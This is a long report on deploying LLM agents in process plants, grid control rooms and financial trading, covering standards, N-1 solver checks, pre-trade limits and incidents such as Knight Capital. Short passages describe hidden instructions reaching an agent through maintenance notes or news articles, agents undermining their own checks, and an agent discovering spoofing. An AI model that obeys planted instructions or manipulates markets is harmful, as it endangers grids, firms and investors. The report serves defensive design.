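IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for securing industrial control systems. Engineers divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the permitted connections between them. They assess the risk to each zone and give it a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with large resources. These levels describe the attacker, not a probability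 of failure as SILs do.

The column might have four zones:

| Zone | Contents | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Maintenance records, office computers | Sends selected notes to the agent zone |
| Agent | The agent and a copy of the plant's readings | Leaves one proposed setpoint for the gateway to collect |
| Control | Gateway, steam controller, operators' screens | Pushes readings out to the agent zone and collects the proposal |
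| Protection | The trip at 3.0 bar, with its own sensor and valve | Sends its status to the control zone and accepts nothing from the agent zone |

If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the agent zone needs another conduit to the internet, which deserves the closest review of all.

Zones limit how far an intruder can get, but they don't check the content of traffic through a permitted conduit. A maintenance note with a hidden instruction would travel from the business zone to the agent like any other note. A harmful setpoint from the agent would also arrive by the approved route, under the agent's genuine identity. Even a plant that fully complies with IEC 62443 therefore still needs the gateway's checks on the setpoint's value.

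### How much authority plants have granted

In the published accounts, Google and ENEOS both moved directly from having operators carry out the software's recommendations to automatic control within limits. Neither account describes a stage in which the software had write access but needed a person's approval to act. There is therefore little plant experience with this arrangement, which many owners would choose as the cautious option for an LLM.

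| Authority level | Purpose-built learned controllers | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Documented use, such as detecting anomalies | Documented use on the Korean test plant, which has an LLM assistant |
| Recommend | Documented use at Google from 2016, and for six months at ENEOS | On trial, in diagnosis tasks replayed from plant records |
| Act after approval | No evidence in these cases | No evidence from a working plant |
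| Act within fixed limits | Documented use at ENEOS since 2022 and at Google in 2018 (current status unclear), with trials in two commercial buildings | On trial only, in simulations, on laboratory equipment and in 14 live runs on one test plant |
| Act without fixed limits | No evidence | No evidence |

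## Deploying in a grid control room

Every switching or dispatch decision on a transmission grid, whoever makes it, must already leave the grid able to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this N-1 security, because a grid of N elements has to work with one missing. Operators apply it in North America under the mandatory standards of NERC, the reliability body for the bulk power system, and in Europe under the EU's System Operation Guideline. The N-1 test is a good starting point for an assurance team because a program can calculate whether an agent's action passes.

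### Two lines carrying 120 MW

Suppose two identical lines connect some power stations to a city. Each can carry 100 megawatts (MW) without overheating, and together they currently carry 90 MW. To save money, an agent proposes raising output at the power stations by 30 MW and lowering the output of a costlier generator in the city by the same amount.

| Total transfer | On each line now | On the remaining line if one fails | N-1 result |
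|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | 45 MW | 90 MW | Pass |
| 100 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW | Pass, with no margin |
| 120 MW | 60 MW | 120 MW | Fail |

After the agent's change, each line would carry 60 MW, well below its rating. But if one line failed, all 120 MW would flow through the other and overload it. The overloaded line would heat up and sag, and it might touch a tree and short-circuit, which would cut off the whole transfer. The control system therefore has to reject the change, even though neither line is overloaded now or would be immediately afterwards. It could accept an increase of at most 10 MW.

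On a real grid, power spreads over every available path, so operators need software to see where it will go. A power-flow calculation starts from the generation and demand at each point and the electrical properties of each line. It finds the voltages and flows at which the power entering every point equals the power leaving it. Contingency analysis then removes one element at a time and repeats the calculation. For quick screening, engineers use an approximation:

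flow on line A after losing line B = flow on A now + d × flow on B now

Here d is the share of B's flow that moves to A. With two identical lines, d is 1, so A would carry 60 + 60 = 120 MW. With three, d is 0.5, because B's flow splits equally between the other two. Cases close to a limit then get a full calculation, which also checks voltages.

To check an agent's command, a gateway like the column's would apply it to a copy of the current network model, run the contingency analysis and block the command if any case broke a limit. It would also have to check every intermediate step of a switching sequence this way, because a line could fail halfway through.

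The limit is sometimes a higher short-term rating instead of the everyday one. If each line could carry 125 MW for 15 minutes, an operator might accept the 120 MW transfer, as long as the city's generator could replace 20 MW within that time. At 2 MW a minute, it would need ten minutes. The gateway would also have to confirm that the generator was running and had 20 MW to spare.

### Standards for operators and their computers

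NERC's standards assign real-time decisions to people. PER-003 requires the organisations that run the grid to staff their real-time desks with certified system operators. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to maintain reliability through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, a definition that excludes discussion of possible options.

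An agent that only recommends fits easily into this scheme, because a certified operator gives the command. An agent that acts after approval probably fits too. If an agent acts within fixed limits, the organisation would have to argue that it is control equipment for which the operator remains responsible. This argument depends on the limits around the agent, because an operator can hardly be responsible for equipment that nobody can explain or stop.

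TOP-001 also requires an assessment of real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes. That is a minimum for supervising the grid, and a 29-minute-old assessment would be far too old to use when approving an agent's command.

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cyber security. They sort systems by their possible effect on the grid, with stricter rules for medium and high impact. As Energy Central points out, almost all these standards were written before generative AI became prominent, and they neither permit nor forbid it. The ordinary rules on accounts, network boundaries and suppliers still apply to an agent with access to a control system.

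The rules on changes fit an agent less well. CIP-010 requires a utility to record a baseline of items such as installed software, open network ports and security patches, and to control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without changing anything in the baseline, so the utility's change process may miss the update. A utility should therefore voluntarily add the model version, prompt and settings to the baseline.

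The stricter CIP rules, for medium- and high-impact systems, also no longer cover most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing, according to an unofficial copy of NERC's January 2026 roadmap for the standards. An agent at a small solar plant might face light security requirements, even though the same product used at hundreds of plants could affect the whole grid.

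### What regulators have issued since 2024

In November 2024, NERC published the white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*. It treats AI mainly as support for operators and creates no requirements. NERC does not appear to have issued a standard on control-room agents since then.

Recent US rules affect the computers an agent might run on. In March 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved 11 revised CIP standards that allow virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual ones. This may make it easier to isolate an agent on a utility's own hardware. FERC also approved new requirements for low-impact systems, including protecting remote users' passwords and detecting intrusions (T&D World, *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*).

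Grid rules address AI more as a consumer of electricity than as a control-room tool. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads" by 31 December, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center*. These loads include AI data centres, whose demand can change almost instantly and destabilise voltage. A headline about mandatory grid standards for AI therefore probably refers to data centres' electricity use. Compliance with those standards would not show whether a control room's own AI agent is safe.

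Grid operators have mostly published plans and requests. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, asked the European Commission to support the "safe deployment of AI tools across the electricity system" as part of a wider digital plan. Neither document sets a test that an agent must pass.

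### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

Grid operators have long let fixed programs control equipment without a person approving each action. Automatic generation control, for example, adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to balance supply and demand. Remedial action schemes are a closer precedent for an agent that responds to emergencies. They automatically detect conditions that engineers specified in advance and take corrective action, such as disconnecting a generator or some customers.

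In the two-line example, engineers could install a scheme that disconnects 20 MW of generation at the power stations whenever either line fails. The remaining line would then carry 100 MW, so operators could safely run the transfer at 120 MW, as long as reserves elsewhere replaced the lost 20 MW. But the city would depend on the scheme. If a line failed twice a year during such transfers and the scheme failed once in every 1,000 times it was needed, the owner could expect an overload about once in 500 years.

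NERC's standard for these schemes, PRC-012, requires the owner to submit a new or functionally modified scheme to the reliability coordinator for review before using it. Planners must re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years, and the owner must test it periodically and investigate each operation or failure to operate. Except in schemes of limited impact, the failure of one component must not stop the scheme from working. The reviewers also consider what would happen if a faulty component triggered the scheme.

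An operator could apply most of these requirements to an agent, and treating a new model version as a functional modification would be a sensible start. Engineers can test a remedial action scheme completely because it has a short list of conditions and actions, but an LLM agent would be attractive mainly for emergencies that nobody had listed, which reviewers couldn't test. A second copy of the agent would have the same flaws, so it wouldn't meet the single-failure requirement in any useful sense.

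Many schemes are active only when someone arms them. Forgetting to arm the scheme would leave the grid insecure, while arming it unnecessarily would risk disconnecting a generator. An agent could recommend arming it as the transfer approached 100 MW, but a fixed rule that armed it above 95 MW would do the same job and be much easier to verify.

### Agents in control rooms today

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses LLM agents to review planned outages. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours in total for each day of outages, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

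One agent reviews the next day's requests overnight, covering more than 500 in under eight minutes. It checks the modelling and the market impact, compares each request with past ones and flags anomalies. A second agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages for new problems. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. Some components are called "autonomous agents", but they only analyse, monitor and advise when events trigger them, so in this report's terms they read and recommend.

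Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO. Gopakumar Gopinathan, an adviser on CAISO's staff, also presented the work at the 2026 meeting where Khuhro's figures come from, and DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026) lists him alongside two OATI executives in a session that OATI sponsored. His appearances make it more credible that CAISO uses the agents, but they aren't an independent measurement of how well the agents work.

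Khuhro reports speed but no error rate. A missed problem matters more than a false alarm here, because reviewers may spend less time on a request that the agent hasn't flagged. When asked how to detect such misses, the panel at the 2026 meeting recommended comparing AI output with classical methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. That defence works only if people examine unflagged requests. CAISO could have reviewers fully recheck 20 of them each night, which would take about 70 minutes. If reviewers found no missed problems in 15 nights, the rule of three would put the miss rate among unflagged requests below 1%, which could still mean up to five missed problems a night.

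Two American national laboratories are developing more general assistants. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system in which LLMs coordinate several specialised agents. One schedules generation, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and identify where equipment might fail. Established solvers do the calculations, while the LLMs choose which studies to run and explain the results. Kibaek Kim, one of the system's developers, emphasises that it makes recommendations and doesn't replace operators.

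The other system is eGridGPT, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, propose combining generative AI with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, to support operators' decisions. They call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight. By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard that runs its model on the control room's own premises, according to Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*. Choi also lists obstacles to wider use:

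- The grid follows physical laws, while the model's outputs are probabilistic.
- Extreme events may lie outside anything in the training data.
- Confidentiality agreements keep most grid data away from developers.
- Utilities' security obligations rule out the cloud.
- It is unclear how operator certification would apply to AI.

Control-room culture is another obstacle. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the same laboratory, NLR, lists "reluctance to simplify" among the principles of organisations that need very high reliability. An alarm assistant is useful because it simplifies, but when it reduces 200 alarms to one sentence about a failed transformer, it may leave out the three that don't fit that explanation. The screen should therefore show which alarms the summary doesn't explain.

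The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has a similar prototype called aLLarMa, which lets operators ask questions about alarms and network data in ordinary language (EPRI, 2026).

| System | Status | Authority level |
|---|---|---|
| CAISO's outage-review agents | In daily use | Read and recommend |
| GridMind | Research prototype | Recommend |
| eGridGPT's alarm dashboard | Research prototype | Read, with recommendations as the aim |
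| aLLarMa | Prototype | Read |
| Remedial action schemes | Long-established fixed programs | Act within fixed limits |

None of the LLM systems in the table switches a line or changes a generator's output. The situation in process plants is similar, except that a learned controller has run real equipment there for years, at the ENEOS column, and the grid has no published equivalent.

### Experiments in which software chooses grid actions

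Most experience with learned controllers on grids comes from simulations. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. An agent controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mostly by changing how lines connected inside substations, and later also by adjusting generation. The agent aimed to keep the grid running cheaply through days-long scenarios. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnected it. Its flow moved to other lines, which could overload in turn until the grid collapsed.

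Later rounds made the task more like control room work. In one 2020 competition, an opponent program disconnected lines during the scenario. In 2021, agents also had to warn a human operator when they expected to fail, without raising so many alarms that the operator would start ignoring them. Successful entries typically combined a learned model with search. They narrowed an enormous number of possible actions to a short list, simulated those, and acted only when a line came near its limit.

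These competitions showed that software can find useful switching actions that people might overlook. But the competitions are weak evidence of safety, because the scores depended on what happened in each scenario. An agent that ran 120 MW through the two lines would lose no points if neither line failed. An operator who wanted to use such an agent would have to add the N-1 test.

Recent LLM experiments mostly test whether the model can run the right study. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) used standard model grids to test agents on N-1 contingency analysis and optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generation that respects the network's limits. The agents gave correct solutions with every language model tested, and smaller models were about as accurate as larger ones. The solver did the arithmetic, which makes these results less surprising. Standard test grids also have complete and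 correct data, which a working control room lacks.

The similarly named *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. To guard against invented numbers, the prompt forbids them, the software forces the model to call a simulation tool, and a final check compares the answer with the tool's output. In its latest run, the system passed 49 of 56 test scenarios, or 88% (95% confidence interval about 76% to 94%). The scenarios are part of a "self-correction" loop, so if the developers used earlier failures on them to improve the system, its pass rate on new cases could well be lower.

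Even a perfect check for invented numbers would miss some mistakes. An agent might simulate the loss of line A but not line B, or run a summer study with winter ratings. Every number in its answer would match the solver's output, but the conclusion could still be wrong.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), whose work Khuhro also summarises, have seen more basic failures. LLMs invented categories of grid data, and some ignored instructions and wrote database queries in the wrong language. These failures are fairly harmless when they produce an error message, but more dangerous when a query runs and returns the wrong data.

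Few published tests let an LLM agent choose grid actions under attack. Xia's simulations, described earlier, suggest that the physics check's quality may matter as much as the agent's.

### Using a physics solver to check the agent

A solver is a much better monitor than a second LLM. It applies the same equations every time, engineers understand it well, and it can test hundreds of contingencies while an operator is still reading the agent's explanation. It would catch the 120 MW proposal immediately, however persuasive the agent's reasoning. Using the solver as a monitor in this way is a form of runtime assurance.

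The solver's weakness is that it checks a model of the grid, which can be out of date. Suppose a third identical line normally runs beside the other two, but a crew took it out of service 20 minutes ago and the model still shows it as working. For a transfer of 120 MW, the solver calculates 40 MW on each of three lines, and 60 MW on each of the remaining two if one fails, so it accepts the action. The arithmetic is correct for three lines, but only two are in service. They carry 60 MW each, and losing one would put all 120 MW on the other.

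Fresh readings could expose the mistake, because the two working lines would show 60 MW instead of the expected 40. Control centres use a program called a state estimator to find such mismatches. The gateway should refuse the agent's commands when the mismatch is large or the readings are old. This doesn't help if the flow readings are as old as the line's status, because the two can then match even though both are out of date.

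The blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows how serious this can be. The state estimator at MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, could not produce a good solution because its model had the wrong status for a line. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to restart the automatic runs, and another line's missing status caused trouble later. As a result, operators lacked working contingency analysis for much of the afternoon. In Ohio, a utility's alarm software had also failed without its operators realising. An agent in MISO's control room would have had either no solver to check it or one with an incorrect model of the network.

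| Problem | Would the N-1 check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's action would overload a line after another fails | Yes, if the model and ratings are right |
| The agent invents a flow reading | Yes, if the gateway takes its own readings |
| A line is out of service but the model shows it as working | Only if current readings reveal the mismatch |
| A line's real rating is lower than the one in the model | No |
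| One storm could bring down two lines on the same towers | Only if engineers listed that case |
| Switching would start an oscillation | No, this needs a simulation of the grid's behaviour over seconds |
| A crew is working on the line | No, this needs a separate safety lock |

Wrong ratings are easy to overlook. If each line is rated at 100 MW, a check will approve a 95 MW transfer, even when hot, still weather has reduced the true rating to 80 MW and the transfer should be rejected. Rafy's simulated check made the same mistake when its ratings were too high. A cautious gateway can lower every rating by 10% or 20%, but this makes power more expensive and may leave operators with no permitted action in an emergency.

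The agent also shouldn't control the check on its own recommendations. PNNL's design lets agents call power-flow solvers and repeat the contingency analysis on actions they recommend, which should improve the recommendations. But an agent that prepares the study can leave out a contingency or use an old model, by accident or because it read misleading text. The gateway should therefore run its own analysis, with data and a contingency list that the agent can't change.

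Even then, the check covers one proposal at a time. Two neighbouring operators could each approve an action that is safe alone, but the two actions together could overload a shared line. RAND has simulated a related problem with several AI-equipped operators. Neighbouring control centres already exchange outage plans and readings to prevent such overloads, but an agent that acted faster than this exchange would undermine it.

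### Frameworks for assessing grid agents

Utilities are starting to develop shared methods for deciding whether an AI tool is ready to deploy. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, whose founding members include NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO. The initiative plans to produce an open-source assessment toolkit, templates for documenting evidence, and a risk framework that covers failure modes, autonomy levels and guardrails. The templates could be the most useful part, because they would require both vendors and utilities to write down what they know about a system's risks.

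A more detailed framework, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), is already available. It has 111 controls in 11 domains, according to Rana's website, *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*. Rana presented it in an April 2026 preprint that maps the controls to NERC's CIP standards, the industrial security standard IEC 62443, NIST's AI risk management framework, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A second preprint, from May, uses the controls to look for gaps in the CIP standards.

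The mapping could save work, since a utility might use one access log or test record to satisfy several sets of requirements. But the five references mainly concern security and the management of AI. They don't include NERC's standards on real-time operations, operator certification or remedial action schemes, so a utility would have to add those itself. The number of controls is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent could have complete paperwork for all 111 and still propose sending 120 MW through the two lines.

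A utility could test a framework by taking a few known failures, such as a line with the wrong status or an unrecorded model update, and asking which control would have caught each one. Only controls specific enough to test should count, as with the constraints from a hazard analysis, and a training simulator is a good place to test them.

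## Deploying in financial trading

For decades, trading firms have let software send orders without a person approving each one. Market rules mostly let a firm choose its trades by any method, but they require automatic limits on its orders and hold the firm responsible for any order that passes those limits. It is therefore easier to deploy an AI agent in trading than in a control room, even though nobody can certify the agent's reasoning.

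### From the agent to the venue

An agent's order goes to the firm's order system, through a series of pre-trade controls and then to the venue. The main European list of these controls is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), better known as RTS 6:

- A price collar blocks an order priced too far from the market, such as an offer to pay $500 for a $50 share.
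- Maximum order values and volumes block any single order that is unusually large.
- A message limit caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations.
- A throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Credit and position limits cap how much a client, a desk or the whole firm may have at stake.

Once an order reaches the venue, the firm has to rely on monitoring. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. It also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

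Suppose a faulty agent sends 50 orders a second, each to buy $1 million of shares at the market price. Each order is acceptable by itself, but together they commit the firm to another $50 million every second. The table shows what each control would do on its own, with illustrative settings.

| Control | Setting | What the agent can send |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the market price | No limit, because every price is acceptable |
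| Maximum order value | $2 million | No limit, because every order is small enough |
| Message limit | 10 orders a second | $10 million a second, or $600 million in a minute |
| Throttle | 100 repetitions | $100 million, in 2 seconds |
| Gross limit on all orders and positions | $20 million | $20 million, in 0.4 seconds |
| Real-time alert | 5 seconds | $250 million before the alert appears |
| Person with a kill switch | Reacts after a minute | $3 billion |

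The kill switch can't cancel orders that have already traded, which at the market price could be most of the $3 billion.

The gross limit works only if the firm adds purchases and sales together, because an agent that buys $1 billion of one share and sells $1 billion of another has a net position of zero but could lose on both. The firm should also count orders as soon as the agent sends them, as RTS 6 requires. If the system counts only confirmed trades, and confirmations arrive two seconds late, the agent will have sent $120 million of orders by the time the total reaches $20 million.

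The agent also shouldn't be able to raise its own limits. Under RTS 6, a firm may release a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the release, and a designated person has to authorise it.

### The American and European rules

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that give customers access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The American entries below mostly follow the summary in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II, the main law on investment firms, requires effective controls on algorithmic trading, and RTS 6 sets out the details.

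| Duty | United States: Rule 15c3-5 | EU and UK: RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Prevent erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders beyond credit or capital thresholds for each customer and the firm | The controls listed above |
| Testing | No specific test of algorithms | Tests away from live systems, conformance tests with the venue, and an annual stress test at twice the highest volumes of the past six months |
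| Controlled deployment | No specific stage, but a general duty to manage the risks | Limits set in advance on instruments, orders, positions and venues |
| Review | At least once a year, with certification by the chief executive | Annual self-assessment and validation report, which internal audit checks and senior management approves |
| Stopping | No specific kill switch | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |

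The duty to deploy in a controlled way suits an agent well. A firm could begin with five stocks, one venue, orders of at most $20,000 and a total position of at most $500,000, then widen these limits in stages. To use the kill switch selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or desk sent each order, so every agent needs its own identifier.

The testing duty is harder to meet. A firm's test methods must ensure that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. No practical amount of testing can ensure this for an LLM agent. A firm might argue that the "system" is the agent plus its limits, and that tests show the combination can't send more than those limits allow. It is uncertain whether a supervisor would accept this. The stress test also reveals little about how an agent would react to a false news story, because it only checks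 that the system can handle twice the usual number of messages.

RTS 6 exempts algorithms, including AI agents, from its testing requirements if they only decide what to buy or sell and people then execute the orders by non-automated means.

The UK kept the European Commission's regulation when it left the EU, and the UK text contains all the RTS 6 duties in the table. The FCA last updated its Handbook's copy of the chapter on testing and limits in October 2025. The EU and the UK can now amend their versions separately, so a firm that trades in both London and Paris has to check both.

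### Knight Capital: no limit after the router

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. According to the SEC's order, its failure began with an update to its router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to venues. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the counter that the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards.

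When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had controls on orders entering the router but no adequate ones on orders leaving it. A program that compared incoming and outgoing orders could have detected the mismatch. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million gross limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to order entry. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the router within about a second. A limit on the firm's net position would have been much less effective, because the purchases and short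 sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only $350 million.

Staff noticed the positions building up. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when volumes were high. The system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run the old function too.

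A team updating an agent could repeat Knight Capital's mistake by leaving one copy on an old prompt or reusing a tool's name for something new. A second person should check every copy, but the firm still needs a limit on orders, applied after the last program that can create one. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup: limits on each order but not on the basket

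Citigroup's London trader clicked through hundreds of warnings in 2022, but the FCA identified the main weakness as the lack of a hard block in London on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London's hard block on value allowed up to $2 billion per order. The mistaken basket contained 349 orders worth $444 billion in total, an average of about $1.3 billion each, so most of them passed. The example of the 50 orders a second has the same gap.

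Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders, and Citigroup would have sold less than the $1.4 billion of shares it sold by mistake.

Missing data made the mistake harder to spot. After typing 58 million into the wrong field, the trader checked the field that should have shown the basket's value. Because a price feed was unavailable, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. The warning about the basket's total value couldn't show a figure. An agent that checked the same field could easily have accepted the number. A pre-trade control should therefore block any order whose value it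 can't calculate.

Within two weeks Citigroup had cut the per-order limit to $250 million, restored the 5% threshold and added a $4 billion limit on baskets. The basket limit would stop a repeat of the $444 billion error, but it is nearly 70 times the intended sale, so an agent that normally trades much smaller amounts needs a tighter one. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's banking regulator, fined the firm about £62 million in total.

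### ESMA's 2026 briefing

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February. It is non-binding, but national supervisors are likely to use it when they inspect firms. Its advice on pre-trade controls draws on a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to the law firm Linklaters. Hard blocks are mandatory, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks, which only warn the trader.

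ESMA defines algorithmic trading broadly to include any trading in which an algorithm determines a parameter of an order, such as its price, timing or size. Algorithms that only route orders or process them after the trade are excluded. The definition applies even if a person intervenes before the order is submitted, as Manta and Marinai also emphasise in *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order that its agent has written.

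CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, an account by another law firm, defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The trading firm has to approve and record the change and retest the algorithm. For an LLM agent, material changes would seem to include a new model version, a rewritten prompt or a new source of news. If the vendor can update the model without notice, the trading firm can't reliably meet this expectation, so it should insist on a fixed version.

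A firm that buys an algorithm or outsources its trading stays fully responsible. It must also be able to suspend the trading without the provider's consent, which it can do by cutting off the agent at the firm's own order system.

MiFID II and RTS 6 don't mention AI, but ESMA wants firms to cover it in their annual self-assessment. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the system works, and the algorithm should be explainable. An LLM can write a reason for any trade, but that reason may not describe what actually produced the order. A firm can at least record the prompt, data, model version, proposed order and result of each check, so that an investigator could establish what the agent did, though perhaps not why.

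### Model risk guidance

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors about the models they use. In the United States, the basic approach comes from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC, another bank regulator, issued in 2011. Under this guidance, banks should have their models validated independently by people with enough knowledge and authority to challenge the developers. The validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, keep checking its performance and compare its predictions with what happened.

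The British equivalent is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

A bank can compare an agent's trades with a simple benchmark and monitor the results each month. It would struggle to judge the conceptual soundness of a rented LLM, because it can't inspect the training data. The practical alternative is to restrict what the model may do. American regulators have been reconsidering their guidance, so a bank should check the current text, including whether it covers generative AI. Neither document is written for hedge funds or individuals trading from home.

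### What professional firms are doing

In January 2026 Ruppert reported that, based on FINRA staff's conversations with brokerage firms, agents were moving from discussion to "early practical deployment". He listed six types that firms were beginning to explore, including agents for customer conversations, software development, fraud detection and trade surveillance. Of the six, only trade execution agents analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out transactions.

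FINRA doesn't report how many firms use trade execution agents, how much the agents trade or how often they fail, so their failure rate can't be estimated from public data. A firm's "AI trading" could also be a conventional machine-learning model that only predicts prices.

Ruppert lists poorly designed rewards among the risks. For example, an agent scored only on the price it pays might wait all day for a lower price and leave half of a client's order unfilled. The article creates no new requirements.

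### Retail accounts that admit agents

More is known about individuals' use of AI agents to trade, because brokers advertise the service. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported that on 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood announced accounts in which a customer's AI agent could trade shares. According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million Robinhood customers overall.

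According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer's agent connects through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link agents to outside services. The agent can read the positions, balances and order history in all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in a separate account opened for it. The customer can tell it to trade without asking for approval.

The separate account is the most useful limit, because the agent can spend only the money deposited there. At launch, the agent could trade only shares, and the customer was notified of every trade and could disconnect the agent at any time (Quartz (2026)). Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* now also advertises trade approvals that are on by default, though it is unclear whether this setting covers agents from outside companies.

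These limits will matter more as the service grows. Robinhood plans to let agents trade options, and it warns in its disclosures that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. A separate account would then no longer cap the loss at the deposit. The wide read access is also a privacy risk, since a hidden instruction in a news article could cause an agent to reveal the customer's other holdings.

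Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place, and the company says it doesn't control, supervise or audit outside agents. In *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, Adoni (2026) names ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro among the other brokers with similar connections. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told him that customers are responsible for an agent's actions as if they had acted themselves.

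The broker that sends an order to an exchange must still apply the controls in Rule 15c3-5, whatever the customer has agreed to. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, suggests that supporting a particular agent could imply that the broker approves of it. A broker that earns a fee on every trade also has a reason to welcome an agent that can trade around the clock. In the UK, firms must consider whether agent trading delivers good outcomes under the Consumer Duty, the FCA's standard for treating retail customers.

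Adoni cites the lawyer Christiana Aristidou, who expects the first question in a lawsuit to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. A broker's log can record that an agent bought 500 shares, but the customer's instruction may exist only in a chat with another company. Brokers and customers should therefore keep the instruction, the agent's version and the result of every check together.

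### Why markets can admit an uncertified agent

IEC 61508 sets requirements for how engineers specify and design a plant's safety functions, because nobody can tell from the outside whether a rare fault remains. Market rules focus on the order, which a program can check against fixed limits on price, size and the firm's total position in well under a second, without knowing why the agent wants to trade. Much as with human traders, nobody certifies the agent's reasoning, and the firm's managers are responsible for the results.

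The harm is also easier to bound. If an agent can only buy shares, without borrowing, a $20 million gross limit means the positions it holds at any one time can't lose more than $20 million. The firm can judge whether it could survive that loss. A chemical plant's operator can't make an explosion tolerable by setting aside capital. This reasoning is weaker for short sales, where the loss has no fixed maximum, and it covers only the firm's own loss. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which affected other investors.

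### What limits on orders miss

Some harmful trading consists entirely of individually acceptable orders. Suppose an agent wants to buy $1 million of a share that trades at $50. It first offers to sell $10 million of the same share slightly above the market price, which makes other traders expect the price to fall. When they lower their prices, it buys at $49.90 and cancels its offers. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. Each order is within the limits, and the total of $11 million is below the gross limit of $20 million. An agent rewarded for buying cheaply might find this tactic without anyone suggesting it.

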